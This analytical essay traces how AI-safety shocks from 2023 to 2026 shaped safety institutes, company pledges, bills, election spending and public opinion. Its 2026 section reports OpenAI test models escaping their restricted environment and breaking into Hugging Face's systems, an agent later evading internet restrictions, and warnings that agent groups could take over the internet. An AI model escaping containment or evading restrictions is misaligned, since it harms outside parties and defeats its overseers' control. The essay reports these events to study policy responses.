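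The events of May are the obvious possible causes of this change of purpose. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. The Independent quotes their joint statement, which listed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Downing Street was therefore referring to existential threats six days before the extinction statement appeared. But TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak asked the three at the meeting why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

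That account is hard to reconcile with the dates, because the Center for AI Safety had not yet published the statement at the time of the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early. *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement* reports that a prediction market revealed the statement more than a week before publication, and so before the meeting. Alternatively, people who were in the room may have later confused two conversations. If Sunak did see the text in advance, the statement had an effect before it was published, and a simple before-and-after comparison would miss that effect.

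There is a better case that the statement influenced the summit. Sunak responded publicly the day after it appeared, saying the government was looking at it very carefully, and announced the summit a week later. In an October speech explaining his reasons, reproduced in the forum post *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, he quoted the extinction statement when describing the gravest risks, argued against rushing to regulate, and proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change. The October quotation does not prove that the statement prompted his June announcement. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) describes another motive, to put Britain at the front of the global effort on AI risk. Most plausibly, ChatGPT prompted the taskforce, the warnings in May turned it towards safety, and Sunak's wish for a leading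 British role made the response unusually large.

American policy work on AI began before ChatGPT. The Biden administration had published a non-binding "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a framework for managing AI risks that Congress had ordered two years earlier. Biden's executive order of October 2023 drew on this work. It also required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share their safety test results.

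When Bruce Reed, a White House aide, explained Biden's interest in AI to the Associated Press, he mentioned fake images of the president, voice cloning, and a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which Biden had watched at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Reed was partly joking, but his account is a reason not to assume that officials responded to whichever event AI safety researchers thought most important.

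The summit seems to have determined much of the timing. Biden signed his order two days before it opened. Sunak had promised the "world's first" AI safety institute in his October speech, and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American one on the summit's first day, the day before Sunak formally launched his. Bloomberg took this as a sign that the United States was reluctant to give up leadership on AI to an ally. The summit's fixed date and the presence of a rival can explain why two governments announced similar bodies within about a day of each other, while ChatGPT and the extinction statement cannot.

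ChatGPT reached all rich countries at almost the same time, so it cannot by itself explain why their governments responded differently. Britain committed £100 million within five months of ChatGPT's release. Congress allowed the US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million for 2024, and most other governments set up nothing comparable in 2023.

### Did people stop worrying?

Polls show that Americans' concern about AI rose in 2023 and stayed near its new level through 2025, rather than falling back as an attention cycle would predict. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the Pew Research Center found that 38% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, almost the same share as in 2021. The share rose to 52% by August 2023, then was 51% a year later and 50% in 2025.

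The surveys are too far apart in time to show how much each event of spring 2023 contributed to the rise. But a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-May 2023, a fortnight before the extinction statement, found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. The statement therefore can't have created the public's fear, though it may have made that fear more respectable among officials.

Legislators kept talking about AI too. Stanford University's AI Index counted 1,247 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 49 countries in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. A later edition, which covered more countries, found that mentions rose another 21% in 2024.

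None of these figures measures attention to catastrophic risk. A person who is "more concerned than excited" may be thinking about jobs or fake videos, and a member of parliament who mentions AI in a speech may be asking for a data centre. Interest in AI as a whole clearly did not fade after 2023, but political leaders became less willing, at least until 2026, to give safety as their main reason for acting.

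### The British institute

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, this made the taskforce permanent after four months spent building a team, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. Its usefulness depended on access to models, which the government could request but not compel. Sunak had announced in June 2023 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access", but months later it was unclear whether the taskforce had secured it, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth*. Perrigo (2023) noted in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* that the companies made a similar promise at Bletchley Park, again with few details. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that most of the companies had still not let the institute test models before release.

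Proper testing began late that year, when the British and American institutes jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release. The first joint test came about seventeen months after it was promised, so the 2023 promises would have looked empty after their first year.

Labour kept the institute after winning the election of July 2024. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, told it to concentrate on crime and national security, and dropped its work on bias and freedom of speech. Some researchers feared that it would also stop studying uncontrollable AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department, denied this. In a letter to Parliament, DSIT defended the institute's remit by citing the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific assessment that grew out of Sunak's 2023 proposal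 for an expert panel. The letter said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals using them.

Britain kept its institute once the excitement of 2023 had passed, but did not plan to let it grow. DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for the institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, which according to a footnote was meant to maintain current operations. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about a sixth less than the institute's 2025/26 budget did. DSIT published these figures in October 2025, before the AI incidents of 2026, so they are the best available evidence of what the 2023 shocks left behind without any reinforcement.

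The money supports a team at the AI Security Institute. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the staff at roughly 100 in May 2026 and described the institute as one of the largest and best-funded government efforts of its kind. The institute itself claims more than 100 technical staff. According to the Star, they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and they report the flaws to the companies to fix. The institute's review of 2025 describes a red-teaming exercise, a deliberate attempt to defeat safeguards, in which it and the security company Grey Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. The institute also publishes free testing software that other governments and companies use.

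Some of the people have also stayed. Hogarth is still chair, and the director, Henry de Zoete, used to be the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to the institute's leadership page. This continuity probably matters more than the name, because the know-how of a body like this lies mostly in its staff and its relations with the labs.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. Spread over the four years to 2029/30, that would raise the planned budget by half. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the increase to that year's security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The increase is therefore weak evidence about the lasting effect of 2023, except that the government already had an institute to give the money to.

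### One American centre, three names

The American institute has fared worse. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report large training runs. The institute's director left soon afterwards. In June Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick complaining that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

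The testing continued despite this language. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie argued at the time that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. Later evidence mostly supports this. The original institute had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that officials could see what the models were capable of. The centre had renegotiated the older agreements to suit the new administration's priorities but had not cancelled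 them.

The agreements lasted partly because the companies gained something from them, whereas a rule that requires a company to do something it dislikes has fewer defenders. Developers can deal with one office for testing instead of a dozen agencies, and both the Commerce Department and NIST describe the centre as "industry's primary point of contact". The centre also tests Chinese models, which has support in both parties.

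The centre has never had much money. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the centre's operating budget at $15 million and called this inadequate for the work the administration had assigned it. At October 2026 exchange rates, the British institute's budget for 2025/26 was nearly six times as large. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to establish the centre in law, thought it needed close to $100 million a year. Without a law of its own, the centre is easy to rename, redirect or silence. A House Science Committee (2026) bill would define its functions in statute and let the Commerce Secretary study moving it elsewhere in the department.

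On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents mainly as a cyber defence measure. It tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains, the order asks participating companies to give the government up to 30 days with any model that crosses a secret threshold before they release it to selected partners. The NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake.

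A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to officials to ask about reports that they had told the centre to stop publishing its findings, and urged them to let it continue (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Any complete ban on publishing had ended by 23 July, when the centre and its British counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a Chinese model. The two institutes were still cooperating after changes of government in both countries and after both institutes had been renamed.

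That autumn the centre was given its third and current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, reported that a presidential order had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, and that technology executives had signed a voluntary self-regulation framework at the same event. Some experts considered the new term "more aspirational than accurate", according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

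The centre's remit has changed more than its activities. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and its website gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It must also guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The website's examples do not include loss of control, the danger that most worried the people who signed the extinction statement. The American body has survived as an institution, but anyone who wanted a government to study whether AI might escape human control would consider that a partial survival at best.

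### Promises, bills and summits

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted the shortest time of the major responses. In July 2023 OpenAI asked the team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, ten months into the four years. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

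Leike and colleagues had published the team's central idea, using AI to do alignment research, in August 2022, so the 2023 shocks were not the team's only cause. The company's pledge failed, but much of the expertise it had gathered moved elsewhere after the team closed. Leike went to Anthropic to lead similar work, and other members stayed in the field.

In August 2024, California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have been the strictest American AI law of the period. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and could have been sued if their negligence led to a disaster. Several large AI companies and prominent Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger.

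Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but also appointed a group of experts to advise on a replacement. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. It requires much less of them than SB 1047 would have. Still, California enacted a binding law 34 months after ChatGPT's release, which an assessment made at the time of the veto would have missed.

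Europe moved faster because it had a bill ready. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, mostly to regulate particular uses of AI such as hiring and policing. Legislators were already debating what to do about general-purpose models, but after ChatGPT they wrote much fuller duties for the models' developers. These duties, which began to apply in August 2025, require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. ChatGPT changed the contents of a bill that was already being negotiated, much as the discovery of the ozone hole strengthened negotiations that had already begun. Without an existing bill, it probably could not have led to a law so quickly.

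The summits continued, but their subject changed. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks, and several governments agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. The organisers of the next meeting, in Paris in February 2025, called it the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, though for different reasons. India held an "AI Impact Summit" a year later. Within fifteen months of Bletchley Park, the word "safety" had disappeared from the names of the summit and the British institute, and it disappeared from the American institute's name a few months afterwards.

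### A brief cycle or a lasting step?

Different responses lasted for different lengths of time, so neither description fits neatly. Declared priorities and voluntary promises were the most fragile. Biden's successor revoked his order by signing a single document, and OpenAI's pledge lasted less than a year. Organisations with staff, budgets and regular business with AI companies lasted much better. Laws took longest, and it's too early to know how durable they are.

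Downs expected agencies founded at the peak of an alarm to outlive it, and much of this record fits his theory. The theory fits less well in that public concern did not decline and AI models kept improving, which gave officials new reasons every few months to want somebody who could test them. These later models may have contributed as much to the institutes' survival as the events that led to their founding. We can't separate the two influences, because there is no country where AI safety institutes were founded in 2023 and AI then stopped advancing.

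The safest estimate is that the shocks led to a modest lasting increase in government support for AI testing. The increase was largest in Britain, where the institute's budget levelled off at around £60 million a year until the events of 2026, and much smaller in the United States, where $15 million paid for useful tests but left the centre vulnerable to each new order. Even these sums would overstate the shocks' effect if governments would have started testing AI anyway. They probably would have done so eventually, given how capable the models became, so the main effect of 2023 may have been to create the institutes two or three years early.

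Those years were valuable because a new institute needs time to recruit specialists and persuade companies to share their models. The British one took well over a year to get regular access. By November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham could also ask the government's own scientists how dangerous AI might become, whereas in May 2023 a prime minister had to ask the companies selling it. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of his appearance before a parliamentary committee, Burnham reads from a letter in which the institute warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He credited Sunak, a political opponent, with founding the institute. The same day, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international safety standards before the next G20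 meeting, which no British body could have taken on in 2022.

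## What did the AI incidents and warnings of 2026 set off?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, judged the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited. The harm was far below the thresholds in state law, so OpenAI had no legal duty to report the breach.

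Over the next four and a half months, OpenAI halted training twice, Anthropic put off training its next model, President Trump created an AI task force, and members of Congress wrote several bills to regulate the most advanced AI. The July incident may not have caused all of this. Apart from OpenAI's first measures, most of it came after 9 September, when seven weeks had passed and much else had happened.

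The behaviour was also less new than it looked. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the incident looked like "a big warning shot" from outside, but that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Anthropic had disclosed one of its own in April. The July incident differed in having an outside victim and worldwide publicity. People were also already concerned before then. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) referred to "heightened concerns" the day after the July incident was disclosed.

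### What the companies did

Within days, executives at other AI companies were pressing OpenAI for details, as Fortune (2026) reported, and an OpenAI spokesperson called the incident "an important moment for AI safety". Several of the measures that followed took much more effort than making such statements.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI pauses its largest planned training run | The July incident and outdated safety rules |
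| 9 September | OpenAI backs mandatory federal rules and four California bills | A jump in AI capabilities |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower development | Faster progress and the July incident |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its strongest models | A new breach of its internet restrictions |
| 28 September (date of report) | OpenAI shelves a model due in October | Poor results in alignment tests |
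| 23 October | OpenAI ends internet access during frontier training | A series of incidents |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it |

The August pause is the most plausible effect of the July incident. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It also tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems. General worry about AI might have led to a pause, but it is unlikely to have led to those specific repairs at the one company whose controls had just failed. The incident may not be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI was also concerned about its newest models' growing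 hacking ability and might have needed stronger safeguards anyway.

The cause of the next move is harder to identify. On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also endorsed four California bills on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots for children, and screening by companies that make synthetic genes. OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and Lehane attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities". He did not mention Hugging Face, but he asked for a rule requiring companies to promptly notify anyone whose protected systems their models break into during testing. A break-in of this kind had happened in July, so this request may be better evidence of what prompted the proposal than its date or Lehane's stated reason.

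Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the July incident, which had hurt nobody and done minimal economic damage. Amodei argued that a more capable group of AI agents with similarly bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

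His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, since the other two depend on other companies and governments.

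In June, shortly before the July incident, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He therefore already wanted faster AI policy before the incident. Over the following months, by his own account, he came to believe that companies must also slow down. He had thought this idea made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. The July incident contributed to his change of mind, but he put faster AI progress first among the reasons.

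Other executives agreed within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the call and promised outside evaluators access too, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya saw the call as a bid to concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company has the least to lose if everyone slows down together. If a slowdown already suited Anthropic, the July incident may have been more an opportunity for Amodei to call for one than his reason for doing so.

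OpenAI then had another failure. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an AI agent got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI later said the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company also decided to cut off internet access during frontier training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) linked that decision to "a series of incidents".

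These measures had immediate causes that explain their timing, but the events of July may help explain how strict they were. The employee who spoke to Booth said that until July the company had usually tried to patch each escape. In September, OpenAI's most important work stopped for eleven days after a breach. That breach may have been worse than the earlier ones, but a stricter response is also what one would expect from a company that had been publicly embarrassed two months before.

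### Anthropic's delay

Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Although the delay came in a year of AI incidents, Amodei denied that any incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted it, and wrote that Anthropic "undertook it proactively" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

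That rules out a breach as the trigger, but the July incident may have contributed indirectly by helping to persuade Amodei of a general policy that later led to this decision. In September he had written that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and a delay to improve safety is the sort of step he was recommending. Such an indirect influence is almost impossible to measure, and the delay should not count as a direct response to any event.

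Opinions also differ on how much the delay achieves. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, used a model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both could be right, because a delay that sets one company back considerably may barely affect the whole field if competitors keep going and the company continues its own smaller experiments.

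The transfer of staff may matter more. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to alignment and other safety projects. That is about as many technical staff as the whole British AI Security Institute has. A company can respond much faster than a new institute or a university department because it already employs the people and they know its models. It can also move them back, much as OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team.

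Amodei added a 14-day wait, which he described as an experiment, between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on improving later models. OpenAI made a parallel proposal for pacing development. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses it alongside Anthropic's. By December the two leading American companies both favoured slowing down in principle, but neither could make a competitor slow down.

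### What Washington did

President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage, according to the Associated Press report *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026). On 29 September he gathered technology executives at the White House, on terms that *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Six companies signed a voluntary accord there, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

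A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which he said was meant to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes a team of four, led by Jay Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, that would coordinate the government's work on AI. Neither the name nor the announcement suggests that the team was a response to a safety failure.

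The force's first meeting suggests otherwise. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported on 16 October that the force had commissioned a study of AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", and had asked one official, Emil Michael, to set up ways of reporting incidents. Including model control is a real change, because the government's own testing centre does not list loss of control among its examples of risk. Incident reporting is an obvious step after a summer in which a company discovered that its models had attacked another company. The administration rejected the main demand of the people alarmed by the events of July, but it took up two of their smaller concerns.

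The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Like the direct line set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the hotline would not require either side to give up anything it is building.

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by 4 December, when the newsletter Transformer reviewed them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The three that stood out would each create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stricter state laws.

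| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before release of an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

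A fourth bill went much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law either.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That clause would have covered the Hugging Face incident exactly, and a bill aimed only at criminal misuse would have had little need for it. The act's provisions on evaluators and on the speed of progress resemble what Amodei had asked for. So the incident and the September essay may have influenced what the bills contain, even if lawmakers would have written some bill regardless. ChatGPT had a similar effect on the European AI Act.

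Lehane wrote in September that the policy window was "open, for now" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. In Kingdon's sense, the window was at best half open. Attention was high and proposals had been written, but the president opposed slowing down and only one of the three main proposals had a Republican backer. The politics may soon change, as Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift and reports growing calls for restrictions. Four and a half months is also a short time for American lawmaking. California's SB 53, for example, came almost three years after ChatGPT.

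Some of the pressure on AI companies in these months had causes other than the Hugging Face incident. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children, modeling their suit on a consumer-protection case against Meta. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute every hostile government act after 21 July to the incident.

### Money in the midterm elections

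Groups for and against regulation were raising money for the November elections long before July. The best known group against it, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 as a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It started with more than $100 million, and its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Lehane helped found it and later called for mandatory federal rules.

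By mid-October 2026 Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million and had more than $20 million left with its affiliates, according to Hashim and Irwin. It spent $8.2 million, over a quarter of its total spending, to oppose Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Bores lost his primary in June, before the incident, to an opponent who has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

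The committee then reported no new donations for the third quarter, which began three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation, and Conway reportedly regretted donating at all. Some of the committee's money even went to a congressman who co-sponsors an AI Kill Switch Act.

On the other side, three groups that favour regulation were paying out money at about the same time:

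- Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported.
- Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million of spending.
- Public First, which Anthropic backs, had given another $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047.

Hashim and Irwin attribute the change partly to the "rogue AI incidents of the past few months" and the backlash to them. They also give reasons unrelated to the events of July. The committee courted donors from both parties and then alienated some with partisan moves, and its founders underestimated how angry OpenAI's employees would be. *Transformer*'s earlier reporting on the committee had contributed to that anger. Any of these reasons could explain why a donor withdrew, even if no incident had occurred.

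Their claim that supporters of regulation were willing to outspend Leading the Future also went further than the totals supported. The three sums above come to about $8 million, well under a third of what Leading the Future had spent, although they leave out Public First's earlier spending. The figures also aren't final, since they date from less than three weeks before the vote. But the direction of spending had clearly changed by October, with new money going to candidates who wanted regulation and the largest fund against it no longer growing.

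### What the public thought

Several polls in the autumn found Americans worried about AI and keen on regulation. None can show how much of the worry came from the July incident, mainly because pollsters did not ask the same question just before and just after it.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It found that 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat). The wording makes concern easy to express, because a person only has to think the threat is possible. Reuters/Ipsos found a lower figure in May 2023, but the two questions differ too much to show that concern rose.

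In the same poll, 30% of people said American AI companies should stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% said they should slow down. Independent safety standards had 86% support, even if they slowed development. These are large majorities for something the president opposes. But Quinnipiac reports only one comparison over time, and it shows little change. In September 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in a poll released on 30 March.

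In a second poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults described AI's development as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow", Fortune reported on 8 October. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The poll also found that 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, although approval of a president on any single issue depends a good deal on what people think of him in general. These results include no earlier wave for comparison.

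Navigator Research's polling comes closest to a usable series. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October, found that 66% of Americans wanted more rather than less regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025. In the ten months between the two waves, AI models improved a great deal, an election campaign got going and the July incident took place, so the six-point rise reflects all causes combined.

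Navigator also asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, and repeated this question more often.

| Wave | Share choosing AI among their top five issues |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

If each wave had around 1,000 respondents, a common size for such polls, chance alone would seldom move these figures by more than three points, so the rise is probably real. Its timing counts against the July incident as the main cause. The share rose by four points between December and August, a period that includes the first weeks after the disclosure, and then by five points in each of the next two months. The incident may have contributed to those later increases, since news can take time to affect opinion and OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),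 did not come out until 26 August. Still, the biggest increases coincide with the arguments of September and the election campaign.

People seem to have changed their minds about how urgent AI is more than about whether it is good. Quinnipiac found that opinion on AI's effects barely changed from March to September, while in Navigator's polls the share who wanted politicians to make AI a priority nearly doubled between August and October. That fits Kingdon's account of how events affect an agenda. In October, AI was level with crime and taxes but still far behind inflation and the cost of living, which 61% of Navigator's respondents chose.

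A poll that happened to be under way on 21 July, if one exists, might provide better evidence. A researcher could compare people who answered in the days before the disclosure with people who answered in the days after, when very little else had changed. Weekly counts of news coverage or internet searches could allow a similar comparison of attention, though they would not measure what people believed.

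### Other causes of the autumn surge

Faster progress in AI is the most serious alternative explanation to the July incident. Amodei listed it first, and Lehane gave it as OpenAI's reason for supporting bills the company had not endorsed before. The timing also fits, because both men describe a jump since the summer. But that progress also partly caused the incident, by making the models capable enough to break into Hugging Face. Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, told Booth that the incident mattered largely because of what it implied about much more powerful models. Someone who expected AI to stay at its July level would have found it far less alarming.

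There may be no clear answer to how much of the response was due to AI progress and how much to the incident. Without an incident, progress would have stayed abstract to most people, as it had for years, and if the models had been weak, the same kind of incident would have looked like a bug, as Sydney's threats did in 2023.

An Anthropic employee's resignation may be a more specific explanation for why the debate took off in the week it did. Berkowitz wrote that the safety debate "broke into the public consciousness" that week because the employee had resigned very publicly and warned of possible doom. Like Hinton's in 2023, the resignation came from an insider, though it harmed nobody and revealed no new failure. It was in the news by 9 September, the day of Lehane's statement and three days before Amodei's essay. Berkowitz added that the essay was not necessarily a reply to it. Three days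 would be very little time to settle a new company commitment and write a long plan around it, so the resignation probably did more to draw readers to the essay than to shape its contents.

The two events could also have reinforced each other. A warning of doom from an unknown employee is easier to take seriously when AI agents have just attacked a real company, and the incident was easier to remember once somebody was discussing it on television. If so, neither would have had the same effect alone, and assigning each a percentage of the credit would be meaningless.

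Ordinary cyberattacks gave people another reason to worry. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. In those attacks, criminals or spies used AI deliberately, which is a different danger from a model acting against its developer's wishes, and polling suggests that it worries the public more. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, against 33% who were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. In Navigator's poll, 44% put safety and security among their two main concerns about AI, but that answer covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and a threat to humanity, so the result doesn't separate people worried about a data breach at their bank from people worried by what they had read about Hugging Face.

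The midterm elections would have raised interest in AI during September and October even without the year's incidents and warnings. Candidates were already arguing about data centres and jobs, and committees on both sides were buying advertisements. The elections also gave politicians a reason to take up the July incident when they did, whether or not it had changed their views. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and proposed a ban on superintelligence. Now that the vote is over, the winter's polls can show whether people still rank AI among their priorities when nobody is campaigning on it.

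## How much of the growth in safety resources comes from shocks?

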